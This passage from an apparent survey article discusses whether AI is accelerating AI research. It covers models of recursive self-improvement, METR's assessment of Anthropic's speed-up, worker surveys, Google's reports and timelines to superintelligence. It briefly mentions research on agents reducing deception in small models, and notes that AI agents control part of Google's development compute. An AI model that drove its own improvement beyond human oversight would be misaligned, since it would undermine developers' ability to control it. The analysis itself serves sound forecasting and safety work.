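A burst can also end because a process nears its natural limit. If software uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, AI can at most double the software's speed. Either way, the acceleration can resume if AI learns to improve something else that matters.

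Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, apply the same idea to a whole research field. People and AI agents look for improvements the way pickers look for apples. Agents are cheap and fast, but can only reach the lower part of the tree. If agents can reach a share h of the apples, the share still unpicked is:

h × e^(−p − a) + (1 − h) × e^(−p)

Here p is the searching people have done and a is the searching agents have done. Only people's work reduces the second term.

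Suppose agents can reach only 60 percent of the apples, so on their own they always leave at least 40 percent unpicked. Suppose also that they search ten times as fast as people for the same money, and that $1 million spent on people alone would leave 37 percent unpicked. If the lab spends $260,000 on agents, 44 percent of the apples remain. Getting that far with people would have cost about $810,000. After that, an extra dollar finds more apples if it is spent on people, so the lab switches back to them. The agents have saved the lab $550,000, but people then make progress at the same proportional rate as they would have if the lab had never used agents.

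In this model, each new generation of agents brings a one-time jump because it can find slightly harder improvements than the last. A second run of the same agents finds much less than the first, so if an agent can make one week's worth of progress, running it twice won't produce two weeks' worth. Cunningham and Shetty, reading the evidence loosely, put the limit for agents in March 2026 at about a week of professional work in one passage and around a month in another. They still expect overall progress to look smooth, because new models come out often and each human discovery gives the agents something new to refine.

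Some of Cunningham and Shetty's evidence comes from a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Over 77 records, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4. Four recent records had help from AI, and the two AI contributions they describe saved about 1 percent each. Muon, a new training method devised by people, had saved 21 percent. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an AI agent work on a similar problem for two days. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that worked together, for an 11 percent improvement. Karpathy had missed all of them, but didn't consider any groundbreaking.

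However, the difficulty of the problems that agents can solve may be rising quickly. Cunningham and Shetty also quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who said that AI had helped to solve about fifty of Paul Erdős's open problems, mostly the easiest, and that about six hundred remained. By October, AI had proved the Unique Games Conjecture with a construction that was new to experts. AI research may not see similar progress, because training methods are harder to check than proofs. But the claim that agents only make shallow improvements describes one generation of models, and later models may do better.

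Cunningham and Shetty also let the agents grow taller by eating the apples. If it takes three apples to grow a centimeter, and each centimeter brings four more apples within reach, then one centimeter of growth leads to another 1.3 centimeters, and growth speeds up. If the tree thins out to two apples per centimeter, each centimeter leads to only two-thirds of another, and growth fades. So the model allows an explosion if there are enough undiscovered improvements just above the agents' present reach. Nobody knows how many there are. Tadepalli points out that the model assumes agents are plentiful, so it can't show what happens when there are too few chips to run them.

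### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

Lambert made a broader case against a runaway in March 2026, though without equations. He argues that a runaway requires models to keep producing better models, each improvement to be larger than the last, and no new friction to slow the process. He expects friction to undermine all three conditions. In his account, AI becomes central to its own development, but as a lab uses more agents and compute, more of the work is wasted or repeated. He still expects rapid progress and socially destabilizing changes within a few years, but thinks the trend will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

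Wasted and repeated work is a good reason to expect slower acceleration, but it doesn't rule acceleration out. It corresponds to a λ below 1 in the Jones equation. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, much of the additional research effort is wasted, but r is still 1.5. "Linear" is also hard to interpret without a scale, since a straight line on the ECI already involves exponential growth in effective compute.

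Lambert also cites the "complexity brake" of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. Allen's evidence was that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. At most, this shows that ideas get harder to find, which estimates of r already account for.

His better argument is that AI's research ability may level off because the goals of research are so broad. A model that gets better at some things doesn't necessarily get better at designing experiments. If so, the human part of the work could stop shrinking, and Tadepalli's capability condition would fail.

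Cunningham and Shetty name Lambert among the people whose observations they set out to model. Their equations support his view that agents hit diminishing returns, but not the conclusion that the loop must fade, because whether it fades depends on how many improvements lie just out of reach. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, the blogger invertedpassion (2026) takes a view opposed to Lambert's, though not in direct reply to him. He argues that a crude form of self-improvement has already begun, with agents helping at every stage of building and using training environments, and he cites METR's finding that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic. That finding is evidence against friction strong enough to cancel most of the benefit, but a temporary burst would also produce a speed-up over one year.

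In September, Lambert returned to the subject in *Where I stand on RSI* (2026). He accepts that OpenAI and Anthropic now have thousands of agents working fairly productively at once. He calls his position moderate and thinks the competitive culture of AI companies in San Francisco exaggerates the risks.

### Can AI judge which research is worth doing?

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analyzing the results. Most benchmarks test the software engineering involved. There is much less evidence on how well AI chooses ideas, the step for which many people expect human researchers to be needed longest.

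In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced researchers score AI safety research proposals written by a model from 1 to 5, discuss their disagreements in pairs and then revise their scores. Before the discussion, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only an estimated 53 percent of the time. *TASTE* therefore kept only 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher had a strong preference and had scored one at least two points higher than the other. Another researcher would agree with these preferences an estimated 77 percent of the time.

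The best model in August, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, or on about 55 of 92 pairs. Guessing would average 46, so the result is less than two standard deviations better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance, though 92 pairs are too few to rank the models reliably.

These results are striking for models that can prove famous conjectures, but they don't establish that the models have poor judgment. TASTE measures agreement with researchers, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which were better. A model with better judgment than the researchers would lose points whenever it was right and they were wrong. One commenter on the *TASTE* announcement calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the model had done little written reasoning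 and couldn't search the web. The test covers safety research, where success is often hard to measure, so its results may apply less to research that makes models more capable.

AI does better when an experiment can settle the question. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AI predicted which of two research ideas would score higher on benchmarks, in some cases better than human experts. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten measurable faults, such as deception, in small models. The agents' best methods beat the ideas of experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. But the agents could test their ideas and keep the best ones, so they could succeed without being good at predicting which would work.

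Other evidence is less favorable. *TastyBench* asked models to predict which papers would gain citations fastest, and they did quite badly, though the paper suggests that citations may be a flawed measure of good research. In November 2026, Hong gave six leading models real tasks from Epoch AI's work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

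A lab can make up for poor judgment by testing more ideas, as long as each test takes little time and compute. If an expert's first choice works one time in three and an agent's one time in thirty, the agent needs ten times as many experiments for each success. That hardly matters when an experiment takes five minutes on one chip, but when it is a month-long training run on thousands of chips, the extra experiments could cancel out everything the lab has gained from automation. So weak judgment slows research more when experiment compute is scarce, and vice versa. Tadepalli's model leaves out this interaction.

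### What eight times as much code shows

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so this doesn't mean that research went eight times as fast. In July 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa worked out what the figure implies.

Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that AI doesn't help with the other half. In the simplest model, a researcher's speed-up is the increase in code raised to the power of coding's share of the time. If a researcher produces 8 times as much code and coding's share is one half, the speed-up is the square root of 8, so the researcher gets about 2.8 times as much done.

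This result barely changes with the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work:

| Elasticity | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

If coding can't easily replace other work, researchers spend less time on it as it gets faster. Producing eight times as much code would then require AI to have made coding enormously faster, which would free most of their coding time for other work. If coding can replace other work, they spend more time on it, so a smaller speed-up per hour explains the same amount of code. The two effects almost cancel when code output rises about eightfold.

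The same reasoning gives some evidence of how well research tasks can substitute for one another. With an elasticity of zero, researchers would want code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding took no time, they could do only twice as much of the other work, so they would write at most twice as much code. An eightfold rise in code rules out an elasticity of zero, provided the extra code is useful. Kwa thinks an elasticity below 0.5 is implausible, because researchers would then have to be coding more than 23 times as fast. This suggests the strict fivefold limit for 80 percent automation is too pessimistic, though coding and other work are much broader categories than the tasks in Tadepalli's model.

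Much of the new code may be less useful than the old, however. AI may speed up unimportant code more than important code, which lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also tends to write more lines for the same purpose. In a METR experiment in early 2025, programmers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines. If the figure at Anthropic is 1.8, the estimate falls to about 2. And people now write programs they wouldn't have bothered with before, such as a tool that draws a diagram of every task in a project. Kwa's best guess is that coding agents make a researcher about 2.5 times as productive, but others at METR disagree.

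The result also depends heavily on how much time researchers spent coding in the first place, which Kwa describes as very uncertain. If coding took 30 percent of their time instead of half, eight times as much code implies a speed-up of only 1.9 times. At 70 percent, it implies 4.3 times.

Research also needs compute, so even an accurate figure for how much researchers speed up would overstate the effect on overall progress. Kwa uses a formula in which progress is proportional to researcher output to the power of 0.55 multiplied by compute to the power of 0.45. If researchers get 2.8 times as much done, progress speeds up 1.77-fold. To double the pace of progress, they would have to get about 3.5 times as much done. This fits Anthropic's statement in April that AI's effect on its overall progress was "well short of" a doubling. In the same formula, tripling a lab's compute, which now takes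 about a year, speeds up progress 1.6-fold, almost as much as the coding agents did.

The eightfold rise in code is compatible with quite different speed-ups. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and half of it has no value, useful code increases 2.7-fold, researchers get 1.6 times as much done, and overall progress is 1.3 times as fast. If all the code is useful and AI also makes the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as fast, overall progress is 1.9 times as fast. Records of how Anthropic's researchers divide their time would help narrow this range by showing how well coding replaces other work.

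## Is AI already making AI progress faster?

AI has probably sped up progress at Anthropic over the past year, though it's unclear by how much. Google still reported no significant speed-up of its own in October. The most detailed evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic is likely improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear instructions and a clear standard of success.

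### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Their team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyze data.

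The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the new trend at about 29 points a year, which implies the old one was about 15.

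Other ways of analyzing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The result depends partly on which models the analysis includes. Adding recent internal models raised an earlier Anthropic estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, in which case part of the apparent speed-up is only a correction. It also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. It's also possible that the other developers sped up less.

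METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in AI progress. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. AI can't yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". The speed-up so far seems to come mostly from people working with AI. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

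### What readers can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's text, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose the redactions and list in general terms what was missing: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

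So readers can examine the AECI trend, but they have to trust METR on the 80 percent figure and the lack of bottlenecks. The missing estimates of algorithmic progress would have been especially useful because, combined with staff numbers and experiment compute, they would have allowed a new estimate of r for a leading lab based on internal records instead of outside guesses.

The full text might not answer the question either. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations remain quite uncertain. Many of Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation, so the newest models' scores depend on a shrinking number of hard questions.

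Two details bear on METR's independence. Partway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. One METR team member had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Neither detail is a reason to think the numbers are wrong, but METR points out that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticizes redactions.

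In its public August risk report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the unpublished version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the unpublished version.

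The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any of these estimates, but it matters because Anthropic's safety policy requires the company to respond if progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the cause. A securities filing in early November stated that Anthropic "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

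### How much faster the researchers must be

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in three steps that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

The first step separates better methods from training compute. Both raise effective compute, but growth in training compute has not sped up, so better methods must account for the whole acceleration. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress per year. For the total to double to four units, methods must contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast. If methods used to supply two-thirds of progress, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, because the overall speed-up may be less than double and AI may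 not have caused all of it.

Next, Cotra allows for experiments, and assumes that labor and experiment compute matter about equally:

pace of better methods ∝ √(labor × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on its old trend, doubling the pace takes four times as much labor, and tripling it takes nine times as much. This gives Cotra's initial range of 4 to 9.

The last step accounts for diminishing returns. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and compute was enough to offset the growing difficulty of research. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the difficulty now grows faster too. The human workforce still grows at about its old rate, so AI has to make up a growing shortfall. Cotra guesses that after several months, the necessary speed-up may be about tenfold.

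The Jones equation shows roughly how fast the requirement grows. As before, suppose that staff, experiment compute and efficiency all used to triple every year, with r at 1 and no duplicated effort. If methods now improve twice as fast, efficiency grows ninefold a year instead of threefold, and total research effort has to grow ninefold too. Staff and experiment compute still only triple, so AI has to supply the rest.

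| Time at the faster pace | Labor speed-up needed if methods improve 2 times as fast | If methods improve 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 9 |
| 3 months | 7 | 27 |
| 6 months | 12 | 81 |
| 12 months | 36 | 729 |

Cotra's tenfold figure matches the middle column after about five months. The right-hand column is hard to believe over longer periods, since nobody reports a 729-fold speed-up. So if these assumptions are roughly right, AI alone can't have made methods improve three times as fast for the whole year since October 2025. That fits METR's view that other factors contributed at first.

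The starting range also depends on the assumptions. If labor is only a third of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill assumed, the range becomes 8 to 27. If labor and experiment compute are harder to substitute for each other, with an elasticity of 0.71, the range is about 5 to 22. At an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labor could not triple the pace. But if overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, METR's figure for all developers, a threefold increase in labor would have been enough at the start.

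A tenfold speed-up would be as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day outside the company. Cotra stresses that this differs from giving every researcher a team of ten, because ten people rarely get ten times as much valuable work done in an hour. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from the company's internal models, which Cotra thinks matches the calculation surprisingly well.

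That agreement would be more convincing if other estimates were closer. Kwa's best guess for the second quarter, based on how much code Anthropic's contributors merged, was only 2.5. Better internal models may explain part of the difference, but a rise from 2.5 to 10 in a few months would be remarkable. Anthropic's researchers may also have needed less help from AI because they had more compute for experiments.

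### More compute for experiments

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but labs also use compute to test ideas. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli argues that a lab whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to expand its research compute too. When Tadepalli accounts for this expansion, AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80 percent to below half.

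Tadepalli uses the same formula as Kwa, with exponents of 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for research compute. If AI makes researchers 2.5 times as productive and the lab raises its research compute to 2.5 times the old trend, software improves 2.5 times as fast. Without the extra compute, researchers would need to be 5.3 times as productive to reach the same pace. A modest speed-up like Kwa's is therefore enough to explain a large acceleration, at least at the start, if research compute also rises above its old trend.

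If the lab bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers faster, AI could still deserve credit for the resulting acceleration. That may be the right way to count it when predicting what the lab will do next year, but a software intelligence explosion would have to happen without the extra compute. So if Tadepalli is right, Anthropic's acceleration is weaker evidence for a software explosion than METR's 80 percent suggests.

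### What workers report

Cotra infers researchers' productivity from the pace of progress. A more direct method is to ask people how much AI helps them. METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026. It asked separately about speed (how long the same tasks would have taken without AI) and value (how much more useful work people got done).

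AI can speed up work much more than it increases the work's value. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of two days, but if the dashboard hardly matters to the project, the gain in value is small. The median worker reported a threefold gain in speed, but a gain in value of only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

METR also asked about other years. The median answer was that AI had made work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and would make it 2.5 times as valuable in March 2027.

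There are good reasons to discount these answers. In METR's early 2025 study, people overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. METR's own staff, who know about that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the new survey. Seven people answered tenfold or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample may also contain too many enthusiasts.

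Anthropic's surveys of its own staff have been smaller. Those for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each, and the fourfold gain reported for Claude Mythos Preview came from a poll of 130 people on Slack. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticized the survey's small sample and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about risk in either direction.

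Experiments should be more reliable than surveys, but they are getting harder to run. METR (2026) tried to repeat its early 2025 experiment, in which developers do some tasks with AI and others without it. More and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who volunteered. And it couldn't reliably measure how long a task took when a developer had several agents working at once.

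The missing volunteers probably include many of the people whom AI helps most, so the experiment is likely to underestimate the speed-up. METR thinks AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but considers its data only very weak evidence of how much more. The surveys probably overestimate the speed-up. The value of AI to an ordinary technical worker that spring may therefore have been below twofold. This estimate doesn't rule out a tenfold figure for Anthropic's researchers in the autumn, since they have better models and far more compute to run them on, but the surveys don't support that figure either.

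### Google's steady trend

Google DeepMind looked for the same effect and found "no significant end-to-end acceleration", according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026). Google also reported that AI is starting to automate some components of the research while people remain involved. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. It also reported that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

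In an interview published a few weeks later, on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, seemed to say something quite different. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* adds that AI agents already control part of the compute Google uses to develop the next generations of Gemini.

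The two statements can both be true if research keeps getting harder, because a lab then needs more and more effort to keep its old pace. Suppose Google has to triple its research effort every year to keep that pace, and people and chips alone would only double it. AI could then be responsible for a large part of the year's gains even though the capability index rose no faster than before, because progress would have slowed without AI.

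The situation at Google may also have changed between the time the October document's data was collected and the interview. Companies also have less incentive to report rapid acceleration in a safety report, where it can lead to stricter safeguards, than in an interview, where it makes them look successful. The October document deserves more weight on pace because it refers to a measured trend, while Kavukcuoglu gave no comparable number.

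Google's result is good evidence that heavy use of AI for coding doesn't automatically speed up a lab's overall progress. It is weaker evidence against METR's finding about Anthropic, because the labs use different models, different indexes and possibly different amounts of AI labor. It fits the lower figure of 1.4 that METR found for all developers together.

### Which forecasts were too low

METR's result surprised many people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. In April, Anthropic had described the effect as "well short of" a doubling. By late September, about six weeks before METR's assessment came out, Anthropic estimated in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of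 at least 1.5.

Whether Greenblatt's forecast was really too low depends on two uncertain numbers, the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it. As a rough guide, AI's contribution alone would have sped up progress by these factors:

| Total speed-up | If AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration | If AI caused 45 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest analysis) | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.3 | 1.2 |
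| 1.9 (main estimate) | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 2.9 (highest analysis) | 2.5 | 1.9 |

If METR's main estimate is right, the forecast was too low with either share. If the figure for all developers is closer to the truth, the forecast was about right. METR's 80 percent is for the current acceleration, so applying it to the whole year probably overstates AI's contribution.

Forecasts that AI would not visibly speed up AI progress look worse. In September, Naam still saw no sign that overall progress had accelerated. Mowshowitz concedes that, judging by public models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace. The unreleased models made that argument much harder to defend. People who watch only public releases may miss an acceleration for months, because labs use their best models internally first.

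AI could speed up research substantially well before automating it fully, and METR says this is now happening. In its May review, METR faulted Anthropic's risk report for overlooking this possibility. Some people had also assumed that the danger would begin only when AI could do all of the research.

### A one-off speed-up or one that compounds

An intelligence explosion needs progress to keep accelerating. One year of faster progress could be the start of that, but it could also be a single jump or a change to a new, steady pace. In points on Anthropic's index, the three cases might look like this, with only the first two columns based on data:

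| | Year before | Past year | Next year | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single jump | 15 | 29 | 15 | 15 |
| A new steady pace | 15 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| Compounding acceleration | 15 | 29 | 56 | 108 |

The cases have identical yearly totals so far, so the totals can't be used to distinguish them. The timing of individual models helps a little. dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that the scores fit a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, but don't fit a jump alone. This makes a lasting change of pace more likely than a single jump, but one year has produced too few models to show whether the slope is still getting steeper.

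AI progress has sped up before without automated research. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI capability that seems to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. People discovered the method behind these models, and it sped up progress without setting off a runaway acceleration. Epoch AI also warns that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to verify, and the same doubt applies to METR's figures.

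Diminishing returns make it harder to explain a lasting increase in the pace of progress by a one-time boost from AI. If a single generation of coding agents made researchers four times as productive and then never improved, the pace would double at first, then fall back towards its old level as the easy improvements ran out. For the pace to stay doubled, AI's help has to keep growing, or the lab has to add research compute faster than it used to. Two or three more years at 29 points a year would therefore be significant evidence about the feedback loop, even though the chart would show a straight line.

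For progress to compound, AI's help also has to grow by more than enough to offset the increasing difficulty. Cotra considers it a reasonable default that researchers will get faster and faster as AI improves, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck in the next year. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on automation and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could be close to automating it fully by the end of that year. Automation that fast could well make progress compound, but Todd's dates assume that the trend continues through the hardest parts of the work.

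The reported productivity gains don't yet show that the loop is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. The threshold was an 11.7-fold gain over 16 ECI points, just below the reported 12-fold gain, but Anthropic's newest internal models are probably well ahead of the model used in that calculation. If they are eight points ahead, the required gain is about 40-fold. Staff are also describing their own productivity, while the threshold concerns total research effort, including experiments.

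Google's data up to October show neither a one-off acceleration nor a compounding one. Workers in METR's survey thought AI's help had grown from 1.3 times to 2 over the past year, and expected it to grow more slowly over the next, to 2.5 times. Their forecasts could easily be as wrong as Greenblatt's may have been. Anthropic's scores for 2027, together with its research compute, would be a better test. If the scores rose by much more than 29 points while research compute grew no faster than before, compounding would be the most natural explanation.

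## How long might it take to get from human-level AI to superintelligence?

The time from human-level AI to superintelligence depends on how large the gap in capability is and how fast AI improves in between. Feedback loops, compute and training data mostly affect the speed. Researchers know much less about the size of the gap. Published forecasts also define the start and end points differently, so two people who both predict "three years" may expect quite different things.

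### Distance and speed

Suppose superintelligence takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first human-level AI. Nobody has measured this gap, so the number is only an assumption. Suppose also that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, which is close to the pace of recent years. Effective compute then grows 13.5-fold a year, and the interval is:

ln(gap) ÷ ln(growth per year) = ln(10,000) ÷ ln(13.5) = 9.2 ÷ 2.6 = 3.5 years

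If AI doubles the pace of progress, the interval falls to about 1.8 years. If labs get no more chips but efficiency keeps tripling every year, it rises to about 8.4 years. Other gaps give these results:

| Gap in effective compute | Recent pace | Twice that pace | No new chips, efficiency triples each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 1.8 years | 11 months | 4.2 years |
| 10,000-fold | 3.5 years | 1.8 years | 8.4 years |
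| 1 million-fold | 5.3 years | 2.7 years | 12.6 years |
| 100 million-fold | 7.1 years | 3.5 years | 16.8 years |

The estimate depends as much on the size of the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence as on the speed of progress. A hundredfold gap would take 1.8 years to close with no extra help from AI, and so would a 10,000-fold gap if AI doubled the pace. The last column is probably too optimistic, since some past gains in efficiency needed larger training runs.

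Progress can also speed up or slow down along the way. If r is above 1, the later part of the distance would take less time than the table shows, but a burst that fades would save less time. Forethought mentions two skeptics, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one tenfold gain in efficiency. Even if that gain took no time, it would shorten the 3.5 years by less than a year.

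A 10,000-fold increase would add about 60 points on the ECI at the slope that Cunningham and colleagues use, nearly four times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. We can only guess whether that would be enough for superintelligence, but we can compare it with at least one estimate. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Forethought cites, thinks a millionfold increase might allow 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast. In capability, each would also be about three times as far above the top human expert as that expert is above the median one.

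If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, a 10,000-fold increase would put the AI about twice as far above the top expert as the top expert is above the median. Some forecasters use that level as their threshold for superintelligence, which gives the assumed gap some basis. But Greenblatt's estimate is one person's judgment about AI researchers, and an AI could need a larger increase to be equally far ahead in medicine or management.

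### Where the interval starts and ends

*From AGI to ASI*, by a group at Google DeepMind, sets a low bar for AGI and a very high one for superintelligence. An AGI has to match the median person at most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence has to outperform tens of thousands of experts who work together on one problem for ten years, and do so about ten times faster or better. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could build a superintelligence and give it the problem.

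The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from AI Futures Project, uses a much smaller distance. It requires a superintelligence to be twice as far above the best person at each task as that person is above the median professional. On the logarithmic scale the group has used for researchers, if the best researcher is worth four median ones, the AI must be worth sixteen of the best. An AI that did this in every field would be a superintelligence by this definition, but it would fail DeepMind's test if a whole research field could still beat it.

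The uneven abilities of current models also affect how long the transition to superintelligence might take. These models can prove theorems that experts had failed to prove, but they still do worse than an employee at ordinary projects. The first AI to match people at everything will therefore already be far better than them at many things, so it will have less left to improve. Unevenness can also lengthen the transition, because superintelligence requires even the AI's weakest skill to be far above human level.

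Superintelligence takes longer to reach from a lower starting point. If each step of capability requires the same factor of compute, as in the calculation from Greenblatt's estimate, going from the median expert to the best one takes another hundredfold increase in compute. This widens the total gap from 10,000-fold to a millionfold and lengthens the interval at the recent pace from 3.5 years to 5.3.

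*From AGI to ASI* describes four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: more compute and data, a new kind of algorithm, large groups of AI systems that work together, and AI that improves AI. All four can happen at once. Only the first has a long record of data to extrapolate from, which is one reason forecasts track effective compute even though the decisive step might be something else.

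Reaching superintelligence could take much less time if a group of AIs counts. DeepMind's definition allows a superintelligence to consist of millions of copies, none of which has to be smarter than a person. The same work estimates that the compute cost of running a given AI falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, the budget for running one AI worker today would cover about 1,000 in five years and 10,000 in six and a half. A lab that also bought more chips would reach those numbers sooner. But 10,000 ordinary workers may not equal a brilliant research field, and nobody knows how well so many AI systems would coordinate.

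### Is there a ceiling on the way?

An AI could also stall before it reaches superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI* lists limits that apply to any intelligent system. Signals can't travel faster than light, and erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy. Some problems can't be solved efficiently, and others can't be solved by any computer. Measurements are never perfectly precise, factories take time to build, and an experiment on a patient can't go faster than the patient's body responds.

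None of these limits is close to the human level of intelligence. The DeepMind researchers think AI is unlikely to plateau at that level, at least if one counts groups of AI systems. The real-time limits matter more for how long the interval lasts, because they slow progress in the skills whose results take years to appear.

Intelligence also has a theoretical upper bound, AIXI, which is a mathematical description of an agent that does best on average across all tasks a computer could simulate, with simpler tasks counting for more. No computer can run AIXI. Programs can approximate it, but the brute-force versions need rapidly growing amounts of compute for each equal gain in intelligence. So the theory describes an endpoint far beyond any person, but not how much compute it would take to get from a human-level system to a superintelligent one.

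Forethought estimates a more practical ceiling on how efficient AI software can become. If the first AI to automate AI research takes 10²⁸ calculations to train, efficiency could improve roughly 10,000-fold before training matched the efficiency of human learning. Better data and learning methods could then raise efficiency further, for a total improvement of between a millionfold and 10¹⁶-fold. Forethought admits that this estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork. A 10,000-fold gap is well below this ceiling. If the gap were 100 million-fold and the ceiling only a millionfold, better software would leave a hundredfold gap, and the lab would need more chips to close it.

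### Forecasts from before 2025

According to AI Futures Project, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach human-level intelligence by 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040 and expected machines to be far ahead of people ten years later, by 2050. Moravec compared the speed of computers with an estimate of how much the brain computes.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil also worked from the growth of computing power. In 1999, he predicted that AI would reach human level by 2029, and he has kept to that date. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he put the singularity in 2045, 16 years after human-level AI. He expected machine intelligence by then to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote.

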